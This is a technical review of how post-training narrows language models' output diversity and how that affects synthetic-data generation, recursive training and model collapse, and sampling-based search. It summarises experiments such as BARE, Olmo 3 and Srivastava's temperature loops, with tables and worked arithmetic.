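*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten answers per question from each model. A program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the post-trained model and 1% for the base model.

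Most of that gap seems to depend on answer length. The comparison cut answers off after 40 tokens, and short answers to the same question share more of their wording. On 50 of the questions, the post-trained model's average rose from 3.02 groups at 40 tokens to 8.30 at 200. But grouping by letter pairs can miss similarity in meaning. Across all 790 questions, all ten answers formed a single group 40% of the time by letter pairs and 79% by embeddings. The 3.58 figure therefore exaggerates the narrowing in wording for longer answers, but may understate the narrowing in meaning. Neither method shows whether the missing answers were true.

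The amount of narrowing differed greatly between model families. Under the same test, post-trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral still gave 7.27 and 7.87 groups. Liu also followed two openly released models through their training stages:

| | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr (SFT, then DPO) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 (SFT, then DPO and RLVR) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

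Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT because the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose more during DPO. But by the number of groups, SFT and DPO narrowed Zephyr's answers about equally, and Tülu 3's later stages slightly widened its answers. Together with the Olmo 3 results, this makes it unlikely that the same stage causes the narrowing in every model.

### Models that vary too much

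All of these studies use the base model as the standard, but its amount of variety isn't necessarily the right amount. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead. Its collision ratio is the chance that two answers from the model match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do.

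The tests covered four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, while the fourth started close to 1. On programming problems, which were scored by structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers. Some of that extra variety probably comes from incorrect programs, because the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

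Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1. A little training could first move a model further from the human level, as when the model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for a survey question with a handful of options but worthless for long text. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over a 100-token answer, which makes the bound 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

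The survey results show that SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its training answers rather than inherently narrowing its output. Thousands of people answering the same question provide a broader target than two teacher models that answer each prompt in a similar style. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for the Think line, although nobody has yet tested it by changing only the teachers.

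### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and fine-tune it separately on three SFT datasets with the same prompts, answer lengths and average quality. The answers would come from a single teacher model in the first dataset, eight teacher models in the second, and human writers in the third. Each fine-tuned model would then go through the same DPO and RLVR stages, and a copy of each would skip DPO. A second base model, pretrained without any assistant-style text, would go through the same steps.

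Before any training, the researchers would sample the base models with an assistant-style prompt, sort the answers into kinds, and ask people who don't know where the answers came from to mark the good ones. They would then track the probability of each good kind through every stage of training. They would need far more than 16 samples per prompt, because an answer that appears 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples.

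The competing explanations predict different results. If pretraining is responsible, the assistant-style prompt alone will produce most of the narrowing, and models trained on the three SFT datasets will favour similar answers. If the teachers are responsible, the model with one teacher will lose good kinds of answer that the model with eight keeps. If preference tuning is responsible, the models will differ little after SFT, and only those that go through DPO will lose the good kinds of answer.

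## Whether narrower synthetic data trains worse models

Developers use synthetic data to train a better student model, so lost variety matters only if the student does worse on real problems. It might do worse because it can't learn from cases the generator never writes. But an aligned generator makes fewer mistakes than its base model, and correct examples may help the student more than unusual ones. In the experiments so far, more varied data usually produced somewhat better students, but errors and unrealistic text could cancel the benefit. In one test, about a hundred seed examples were enough to remove the aligned generator's disadvantage.

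### What duplicates cost

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. An engineer collects seeds, such as example problems, documents or topics.
2. A model writes candidates from prompts that contain the seeds.
3. Programs or model judges reject the bad candidates.
4. A program compares the rest and removes near-duplicates.
5. The student trains on the remaining items.

Diversity is lost at the second step, or at the first if an aligned model also writes the topics. Removing the duplicates then means generating more candidates to get the same number of distinct items. If 60% of the candidates are near-duplicates, 10,000 distinct items take at least 25,000 candidates. At eight model calls per candidate, as in NVIDIA's SQL pipeline, that is 200,000 calls instead of the 80,000 needed without duplicates. Five of the eight calls went to judges, so removing duplicates before judging would cut the total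 to 125,000.

The duplicate rate also rises as the pool fills up. Suppose a generator can write 11,000 sufficiently different items and writes each equally often. The first 5,000 distinct items take about 6,700 candidates, and the next 5,000 take about 19,700. Another 900 would take 25,000 more. A generator with 50,000 possible items would reach 10,000 after only about 11,200 candidates. The narrow generator therefore produces new items efficiently at first, but near its limit the engineer has to change the seeds because generating more candidates adds few new items.

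An engineer can also loosen the filter and keep items that are more alike. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested the trade-off between variety and quantity by training text classifiers on synthetic examples. Strict filtering made the accepted ideas more varied but left fewer of them, and it helped the classifier only when enough examples remained. The paper suggests relaxing the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 when the trained model's performance is the main goal.

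### Base-Refine

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned models as data generators by testing student models trained on their output. The title of their paper, *BARE*, is short for Base-Refine, a method in which a base model drafts each item and an aligned model corrects it. For the main mathematics test, they gave the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 70B three example problems from GSM8K and had each generate 1,000 new ones. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on each set and tested it on 500 real problems.

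The base model's problems were more varied, with a mean embedding similarity of 0.313 compared with 0.421 for the aligned model. The base model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the aligned model at 1.0, so the sampling settings can't explain the difference. But the base model also made more mistakes. In one of its problems, 45 pupils travel in buses that hold 23 each, and its solution was to rent one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The refining model clarified the question and changed the answer to two buses.

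The table shows the student's accuracy after training. Before training it was 21.8%.

| Who wrote the drafts | No refining | Refined by aligned Llama 70B | Refined by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned Llama 70B | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Base Llama 70B | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

Using base rather than aligned drafts added four or five points in every column, while refining with GPT-4o added about 13 points in both rows. Refining hardly changed the similarity scores, so its benefit presumably came from better problems and solutions. Correcting the data therefore helped more than varying it. All three gaps between base and aligned drafts favour the base model, but with only 500 test problems, none reaches two standard errors.

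The 17.8% is also uncertain, because the paper gives that figure in its main results but 22.4% for the same set-up in an appendix. If the second figure is right, unrefined base data had no advantage. The headline improvement of 101% compares 35.8% with 17.8%, so it includes the effect of GPT-4o's corrections as well as that of using the base model. When GPT-4o refined both kinds of draft, base drafts improved accuracy by 16%.

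A student model trained on 1,000 real GSM8K problems scored only 26.6%. Even students trained on the narrower aligned drafts scored higher after GPT-4o had refined those drafts, so the low score probably has more to do with how the solutions were written than with variety.

### More seeds, other tasks

Three seeds is a severe restriction. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues enlarged the seed set to 3,000 and drew three examples at random for each prompt, the accuracy of the student trained on unrefined aligned data rose from 17.8% to 33.4%. With Base-Refine, it rose from 29.8% to the same 33.4%. The two methods converged at about 100 seeds. A developer who can collect a hundred good examples may therefore not need a base model, at least for a dataset of this size and subject.

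The results on five other tasks are mixed. For these tasks, the refiner was the aligned Llama model of the same size. Scores are percentages, and the spam score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | 8B aligned | 8B base | 8B refined | 70B aligned | 70B base | 70B refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting spam | 75 | 79 | 87 | 85 | 82 | 77 |
| Sorting newsgroup posts | 26 | 41 | 40 | 30 | 29 | 49 |
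| HotpotQA (general questions) | 49 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 72 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 79 |
| Predicting a program's output | 21 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 26 |

With 8-billion-parameter generators, data from base models beat data from aligned models on four of the five tasks. With 70-billion-parameter generators, data from aligned models did at least as well on all five. Many of the gaps are small, and the HotpotQA and PubMedQA tests had only 100 questions each, so a one-point gap on either is a difference of one question.

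On the programming task, the base model's output was less varied than the aligned model's because it kept repeating phrases from the three examples. At 70 billion parameters, its similarity score was 0.468, compared with 0.389 for the aligned model. At 8 billion parameters, the base model's output was again less varied, yet its data trained the better student. Lowering the aligned 8B model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 made its programming questions more alike, and the accuracy of the student trained on them rose from 20.1% to 22.9%.

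Could prompting have supplied the missing variety? Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tried several methods with GPT-4o on the mathematics task:

| Method | Mean similarity | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One problem per call | 0.427 | 22% |
| Each problem different from the earlier ones | 0.398 | 17% |
| Several problems in one response | 0.347 | 25% |
| Personas | 0.308 | 24% |
| Base-Refine (8B base drafts, refined by GPT-4o) | 0.295 | 33% |

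Personas made the problems almost as varied as Base-Refine did, but mostly by changing incidental details of the story. A student trained on the persona problems still scored nine points lower than one trained on Base-Refine's. This gap is weaker evidence for base models than it seems, because only Base-Refine had a second pass to correct errors. When GPT-4o corrected the aligned 70B model's narrow drafts, a student trained on them scored 31%, so the second pass may explain most of the gap.

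Zhu, Asawa and colleagues also generated 10,000 items with the 8-billion-parameter models for two of the tasks. Base-Refine data still beat aligned data, by five points on programming and one on PubMedQA. The students trained on 10,000 items all did worse than those trained on 1,000, but they also made half as many passes through the data.

### Experiments that changed only the variety

Base and aligned models differ in accuracy and style as well as output diversity, so a cleaner test keeps the generator fixed and changes how diverse its data is.

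*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varied the diversity of synthetic data by changing the number of seed problems. With one seed, every synthetic problem was a variant of a single GSM8K problem. With the whole GSM8K training set as seeds, the synthetic set should be about as varied as the original. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter base model on sets between these extremes, and accuracy on real problems correlated with the variety of the training set. This fits the seed experiment with Base-Refine. More seeds probably help because they cover more of the kinds of problem in the test.

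Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, built seven datasets of increasing variety for each of two tasks. They lowered variety in questions about long documents by replacing new questions with paraphrases of existing ones, and adjusted variety in five-sentence stories by changing the number of topics. They trained models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 30,000 examples, then measured test loss, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

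In the main experiment, more varied synthetic data lowered the loss on both tasks, but the same amount of real data always did better. The synthetic stories were worse to train on than the real ones, even though their wording was more varied. They were also much less like the test data. On the paper's measure, the distance between synthetic and real data was between 2.5 and 3.0 for stories and about 0.01 for questions. Replacing even 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones raised the loss.

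The results differed when synthetic examples were added to a small real dataset instead of replacing real examples. Adding synthetic questions to about 2,200 real document questions helped, but less varied additions helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding synthetic stories gradually made the model worse. In separate runs on document questions, the smallest model did worse as variety rose, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined.

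Zhu, Lin and colleagues conclude that moderate variety is best when real data is scarce. Their results do not establish how much variety is best, because the most varied data did best in one experiment but worse than less varied data in others. They also measured variety by counting distinct five-word sequences, and their more varied question sets tended to have longer answers. Test loss is biased too, because a student scores better when it matches the style of the real dataset, even where another style would be just as good. The experiments do show that variety helps little if it makes the data less like what the student will encounter.

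### Several teachers instead of one

The Olmo 3 results suggested that using too few teacher models might make a student model's output less diverse. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested something close to this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and replaced the answers with ones from either a Llama model or four models including Llama. They then fine-tuned aligned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each synthetic version and on the original.

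Students trained on four sources predicted held-out human answers better than students trained on one, and better than the same models before fine-tuning. Their own answers were also less predictable to the original Llama model, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. For the 8-billion-parameter student, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after four, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four sources instead of one therefore closed only a small part of the gap with training on human answers.

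However, the main one-source condition used the student's own model as the source, so the comparison changed both the number of sources and whether the student learned from its own model. A student trained only on Qwen's answers would also have produced text that was unlikely under the original Llama model, without necessarily being more varied. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured language, safety and bias rather than ability at a task. Their results are a reason to try several teachers, but they don't show that the student will solve more problems.

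### When a whole outcome is missing

Narrowing does the most damage when it removes a category that the student model has to recognise. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) compares methods for generating synthetic mathematics tutoring sessions. In two of them, a small planning model chose a sequence of moves, such as giving a hint, and a large language model wrote the dialogue. The two planners had the same architecture and reward, but one was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each plan with probability proportional to its reward rather than to maximise reward. In a third method, the language model wrote the whole session without a plan.

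Simple classifiers were trained on 1,500 synthetic sessions from each method and tested on real sessions. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the two possible outcomes, when GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the synthetic sessions. Coverage is how much of the range of real sessions the synthetic ones span.

| Training data | Coverage | Was the student's confusion resolved? | Did the student have a breakthrough? |
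| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real sessions | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GFlowNet plans | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| No separate plan | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning plans | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Always guessing the more common outcome would score 0.37 and 0.41 on the two questions, so the reinforcement learning data was useless for both. The classifier that scored 0.29 did as well as if it had always predicted the rarer outcome. Most likely, nearly all its training sessions ended the same way, and it learned to give one answer. A developer could have found this by counting outcomes in the data before training.

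The contrast between the two planners is good evidence that extreme narrowing can ruin a dataset. It applies less directly to ordinary language-model pipelines, because the planner was a small network and the students were logistic regression classifiers. Coverage also did not predict which data would work best, since sessions written without a plan scored lower than those from reinforcement learning but trained much better classifiers. No method did appreciably better than guessing on a third outcome, whether the session drifted off topic.

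### Pretraining on rewritten web pages

All of these experiments used small datasets. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens by having models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials or lists of questions. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter student models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half ordinary web text, and averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks.

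Data from SmolLM2, a small open model, gave a score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for data from Qwen 3 at the same size of 1.7 billion parameters. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the gap is probably real. It is surprising because Qwen followed the instructions better. Among 1,000 mathematics problems from each model, all of Qwen's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But 115 of Qwen's problems began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times.

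Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen's repetition "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than consistent formatting. The evidence that repetition caused the gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Both generators were aligned models, and SmolLM2 had trained specifically on rewriting text, which Niklaus and colleagues give as a likely reason for its success. Across the wider set of generators, the correlation between rigid formatting and student performance was only −0.29. An identical opening is also a superficial kind of repetition, which a program could delete or a prompt could vary.

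Ordinary web text supplied some of the variety that the generators did not. Student models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on an even mix of tutorials and web text scored 14.3. The web text mainly helped with everyday language and common sense. For mathematics problems, mixing made almost no difference (15.2 and 15.3). In a test of different proportions, student models did best with 60% to 80% synthetic data.

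The format of the rewritten text mattered more than the size of the generator. Training on pages rewritten as mathematics problems gave a score of 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset. In this setup, the source pages supply most of the content and variety.

A generator's accuracy matters more when it has to supply the solutions itself. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a student's accuracy on a cybersecurity task rose from 40% to 65%, close to its teacher's 70%, then levelled off at about 128,000 examples. On GSM8K, where the teacher scored 88%, the student reached 75% and was still improving. More varied questions probably wouldn't have helped much on the cybersecurity task, because the teacher would have answered many of them wrongly.

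### A fair comparison of generators

No published experiment has compared base and aligned generators under equal conditions. A fair comparison would give both the same thousand seeds, with a different selection in each prompt. It would use the same refining model, correctness checks and duplicate threshold for both, and train several student models on each dataset to measure the variation between runs.

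The researchers would need to make the comparison twice. In the first version, both generators would get the same total computing budget, including rejected candidates, refining and judging, and each student would train on the items that were kept. A developer could use the result to choose a generator. In the second, both datasets would have the same number of distinct, correct items, regardless of how much computation they took to produce. If the students then scored equally well, including on rare types of problem, diversity loss would only increase the computation needed to produce the data. If the aligned generator's student still failed on the rare types, extra sampling would not have filled the gap in its data.

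## Whether aligned generators speed up model collapse in recursive training

A student model may write training data for the next model, which then writes data for the one after it. Losses of variety can compound in this loop, so narrowing that hardly hurts the first student might seriously harm the tenth. Aligned models probably write most of the machine-made text in circulation, because people mostly use chat assistants. If each model produces a narrower range of text than it learned from, alignment will speed up model collapse. Theory makes this plausible, and experiments with sampling temperature support it indirectly. But no published study appears to have run the same loop for several generations with both base and aligned generators, each used in its normal way.

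### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each new model on the previous model's output. Rare material disappeared first, and within ten generations the language model was repeating phrases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the simplest version of the result. If someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous curve, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

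Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that test error stayed bounded when each generation's output was added to the original dataset instead of replacing it. In the bell-curve version with 100 new samples per generation, a formula that Qiao and colleagues take from later work gives a long-run expected variance of about 98% of the original.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, note that the term has no agreed formal definition, and refer to a 2025 discussion by Schaeffer and colleagues. Some researchers use it to mean shrinking variance, while others mean worse results on held-out tests. A model that learns to solve every test problem by the same method has collapsed under the first definition, even though its test results have improved.

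### Sampling error and sharpening

A bell curve with variance σ² can lose variance in two ways. One is sampling error. The usual maximum-likelihood fit to n samples has an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ², so with 100 samples each generation loses 1%. After ten generations, 0.99^10, or about 90%, is left. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still shrinks, while a few runs with very large variance hold up the average.)

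The other is sharpening, in which a generator gives common outputs more probability than its training data did. Suppose each generation raises the density to the power 1.25, which is what a temperature of 0.8 does to the distribution of a single token. The density exp(−x²/2σ²) becomes exp(−1.25x²/2σ²), a bell curve with variance σ²/1.25. Each generation keeps 80% of the variance, so ten generations keep 0.8^10, or about 11%. Sampling error alone would take 222 generations to remove that much variance.

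A larger dataset reduces only the loss from sampling error. With a million samples per generation, sampling error would remove about 0.001% of the variance over ten generations, but sharpening would still remove 89%. The table assumes unlimited samples, so all the loss it shows comes from sharpening.

| What happens in the loop | Variance left after 10 generations | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
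| The first model sharpens, and later ones copy it faithfully | 80% | 80% |
| Every model sharpens, and its output replaces the old data | 11% | practically none |
| Every model sharpens, and its output joins all the old data in equal batches | 66% | 27% |
| Every model sharpens, and each new dataset is 10% fresh human data | 38% | 36% |

This example is only an illustration, because real post-training does not raise every probability to the same power and the exponent of 1.25 is arbitrary. It does show why an aligned generator could matter far more than sampling error, and that the damage compounds only if every generation sharpens the distribution again. If a developer aligns one model and then trains a series of plain imitators on its output, the loss from sharpening occurs once. It can recur if each new model goes through preference tuning before it writes data for the next.

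Keeping the old data slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because the original human data becomes a shrinking share of the pool. A steady supply of fresh human data stops the decline at a level that depends on the size of the supply.

### Loops run at different temperatures

Sampling below a temperature of 1 is the easiest way to sharpen a real language model. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, had the small model GPT-2 continue passages from novels, fine-tuned it on the results, and repeated this for nine generations. He varied the temperature used to generate the training text but measured every model with the same sampling settings. The table compares the ninth generation with the starting model, averaged over five runs.

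| Temperature of the training text | Change in the number of different words | Perplexity on a held-out novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | −95% | 11.6 times as high |
| 0.9 | −87% | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | 45 times |

Sharpening the output distribution slightly, by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9, doubled the loss of vocabulary. Raising the temperature above 1 added words, but the models became much worse at predicting human prose, so many of the new words were probably errors.

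A developer could easily miss the loss of diversity because individual passages looked more varied. At a temperature of 1, the share of different words within 100-word passages rose from 0.75 to 0.84, even as the total vocabulary shrank by 43%. The share rose because the models used "the" and other function words less and spread their remaining vocabulary more evenly.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-Generated Text Detection Prevents Language Model Collapse*, found a similar sensitivity to decoding settings. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 cut the diversity of both their models by 70% over the course of recursive training. Test performance fell fastest when the models always generated the most likely continuation.

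Both experiments trained each generation on newly generated text. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, tested whether keeping old data helps when the generator favours its likelier outputs. They used a small recurrent language model and let its output accumulate alongside the original novels. Accumulation did little harm at a temperature of 1, but at 0.7 the loss on held-out text grew about 90 times as fast. In a simpler test with a ten-state random process, the model drifted towards always making the same move from each state, even though the original data stayed in the pool. That test ran for 5,000 generations, more than most developers will ever run, and by the end the original data made up less than 0.1% of the pool.

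These results support the sharpening mechanism but do not measure the effect of alignment. Temperature affects every token in the same way, while post-training changes some answers a lot and others very little.

### Base and instruction-tuned models in the same loop

A side experiment by Srivastava comes closest to a direct comparison. He ran two pairs of small models through nine generations, with three runs each, and counted how many different words they lost. One set-up used a top-p cut-off of 0.80, which discards unlikely tokens, and the other had no cut-off.

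| Model | Words lost with the cut-off | Words lost without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-360M, base | 88% | 17% |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruction-tuned | 88% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 83% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 86% | 26% |

The sampling cut-off had an enormous effect here, while post-training had almost none. Taken at face value, this suggests engineers should worry about their sampling settings before alignment.

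The experiment is a weak test of alignment, though. All four models received raw passages from novels, without the chat format that marks a user's request. Given such input, an instruction-tuned model behaves much more like a base model, so the experiment may never have triggered the narrowing that post-training causes. No generation went through preference tuning again, either. Counting words would also miss any narrowing in content. A better test would give the models ordinary requests, repeat post-training on each generation of the aligned models before it wrote the next dataset, and count kinds of answers as well as words.

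Such a test would also need to handle random numbers carefully. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced rapid collapse in their own training loops to a quirk of the widely used inference program vLLM. If an engineer sets one random seed for a batch, every request in the batch gets the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next generation. Training then raises the probability of the phrases those draws tend to produce, which makes the same draws more likely to produce them again.

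The share of distinct four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the seed was reused, but ended at 0.95 with a new seed each generation. Giving every request its own seed prevented the rapid loss in all seven base models where it had occurred. Data from at least one peer-reviewed study of model collapse seem to show the same seed reuse, so some reports of very fast collapse may describe the effect of a software setting. Even with independent seeds, three of the eight models tested became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high.

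### Selecting data by preference

Alignment can also enter the loop through the choice of data. Users of image generators, for example, often get four pictures and keep one, and the kept pictures end up in public datasets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when models train repeatedly on such choices. If people choose among many candidates according to a reward r, the next model's distribution is

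p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over the current model's output. After t rounds the factors have multiplied to exp(t·r(x)). This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 0.1. With only a few candidates the effect is weaker, because one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most the number of candidates.

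The same arithmetic applies to repeated preference tuning. If developers tune every generation towards the same reward with β = 0.1, and each generation starts as a perfect copy of the one before, ten generations are equivalent to one with β = 0.01. For two answers that start out equally common and whose rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer would be 2.7 to 1 after one generation and about 22,000 to 1 after ten. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect aligned generators to speed up collapse. But it depends on perfect copying, and pretraining the next model on large amounts of human text would undo much of the concentration.

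Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward eventually vanishes, but more than one answer can remain. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, as they do at the KL-penalised optimum, so a loop that rewards every correct solution equally would in theory keep its mix of methods. A loop that follows a judge's slight preferences among stories would end with very few stories.

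Selecting outputs with more than one reward can prevent this. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) considers a loop that applies one reward with probability q and another otherwise. If the two rewards favour clearly separate kinds of output, both kinds survive, in shares close to q and 1 − q. The guarantee weakens when each reward also gives some credit to the other kind. With an even split and modest overlap (a leakage factor of 0.1 in the paper's formula), each kind keeps between 44% and 56% of the output. If one reward were used only 5% of the time, the formula would no longer guarantee that the kind it favours survives at all. A minority preference therefore needs to be used often enough in selection, and variety within each favoured kind can still shrink.

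### What a verifier does and does not protect

Most practical pipelines select outputs by correctness. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *Beyond Model Collapse*, that this selection prevents collapse. They trained a model to compute eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) and had it propose 50 answers per problem. At least one answer was accurate to within 1% on 60% of the problems, but the model's first choice was that accurate on only 19%, so the model often failed to pick out good answers it had generated.

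The verifier that selects the training data does not have to be perfect. In the idealised two-class problem that Feng and colleagues solve, training on unlimited data succeeds if most of the accepted labels are correct. Suppose a generator labels 60% of examples wrongly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted labels are then correct, which is enough for training to succeed.

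In this work, models produced only the answers. The questions came from outside, so their range could not narrow from one generation to the next. This design is useful for a pipeline, but the results therefore concern accuracy and offer little evidence about diversity.

A verifier checks each item separately, so it can't detect that the dataset already contains a thousand similar ones. If a common solution method starts out nine times as frequent as a rare one, filtering with a perfect verifier leaves that ratio unchanged. If the generator also raises the odds to the power of 1.25 in each generation, they reach about 800 to 1 after five generations, even though every solution in the dataset is still correct.

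An imperfect verifier can make this worse. If it accepts 90% of solutions that use the common method but only 60% of those that use the rare one, perhaps because they look unfamiliar, the odds favoring the common method grow by half each generation. They would rise from 9:1 to about 68:1 in five generations, even without any sharpening.

Yi and colleagues, for example, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, each time keeping the 10% of images that a verifier found most realistic. The pictures improved until they were nearly as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from up to 60,000 real images, so it added outside information. They selected images separately for each digit, because otherwise the digits that the model drew easily would have dominated the selection. Even then, they report,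 the verifier rejected too many of the forms that were hard to generate.

They also proved, for linear regression, that repeated verification pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. The model therefore converges to the truth if the verifier is unbiased. With a slightly biased verifier, the model improves at first, but the gains then stall or reverse.

Qiao and colleagues study selection against a bad reference, such as when a hospital checks synthetic patient records against its own few patients. In their bell-curve model, selection towards one fixed target drives the variance to zero even when all earlier data stays in the pool. The variance declines as a power law in the number of generations, as in the accumulation row of the table above. Their proof also covers best-of-n selection with a fixed preference, but not a proof checker that accepts any valid proof, because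 such a checker has no single target.

Protecting variety requires a check on the whole dataset, such as Yi and colleagues' quota for each digit. When engineers can't list the categories in advance, they can at least compare each generation's data with the original human data.

### Human data and new teachers

The usual reply is that nobody runs a closed loop, because developers add human text, filter the output, and replace their teacher models with better ones. Of these measures, adding human text has the best evidence behind it. When Srivastava mixed 10% real text into each generation's training data, perplexity on the held-out novel rose only 1.6 times, compared with 43.5 times in a loop with no real text. The mixed loop also used a looser top-p cut-off and trained for more steps, so the real text may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is very large.

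Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested a setup closer to a working pipeline. They ran five rounds with each of five small models, most of them instruction-tuned. In each round, the model wrote new problems and a stronger outside model checked the answers. They kept all the human data in the pool and trained a fresh copy of the starting model each round, so any loss of diversity could pass from one round to the next only through the data.

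Luo and colleagues found no collapse in the five models they tested. With a standard method of generating problems, all five ended with slightly higher average scores on four reasoning benchmarks than they began with. But they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points below the same models trained on the human data alone, so the synthetic problems hurt performance. When the researchers targeted each model's weaknesses and kept only problems of intermediate difficulty, the models finished 0.7 to 1.0 points above the human-data versions, and one kept improving for nine generations.

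Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at skills it already had, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. The skill estimates are rough because a language model assigned the skills to the problems. Still, they are consistent with a loop in which a model mostly writes the kinds of problem it already solves well, and they show that average accuracy can rise while coverage falls. The study had no matched base models, so we can't tell whether alignment contributed.

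New teachers are a less certain safeguard, because a better teacher brings in new information only if it learned from something other than the loop's own output. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports that adding more models to a loop could worsen collapse in models that caption or generate images. Adding models that had learned from human data and did not retrain inside the loop helped. Language-model teachers that all learned from the same earlier models could have the same gaps, and a developer who counted them as independent sources would then overestimate the variety in the pipeline.

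## Whether narrowing limits best-of-n, voting and tree search

A search pipeline draws many answers to one problem and needs only one of them to be right. Post-training makes each answer more likely to be right, but it can also make the model repeat the same wrong approach. In most published tests, aligned models do better with up to tens of samples per problem, and their base models catch up or move slightly ahead at a few hundred. A pipeline benefits from the base model's lead only if it can identify the right answer.

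### How narrowing affects pass@k

Separate calls with the same prompt and settings are independent draws, so pass@k on a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is right. With a perfect verifier, diversity therefore matters for a single problem only through its effect on p. Two models that each solve a problem 5% of the time have the same pass@k on it, even if one makes the same mistake every time it fails and the other makes fifty different ones.

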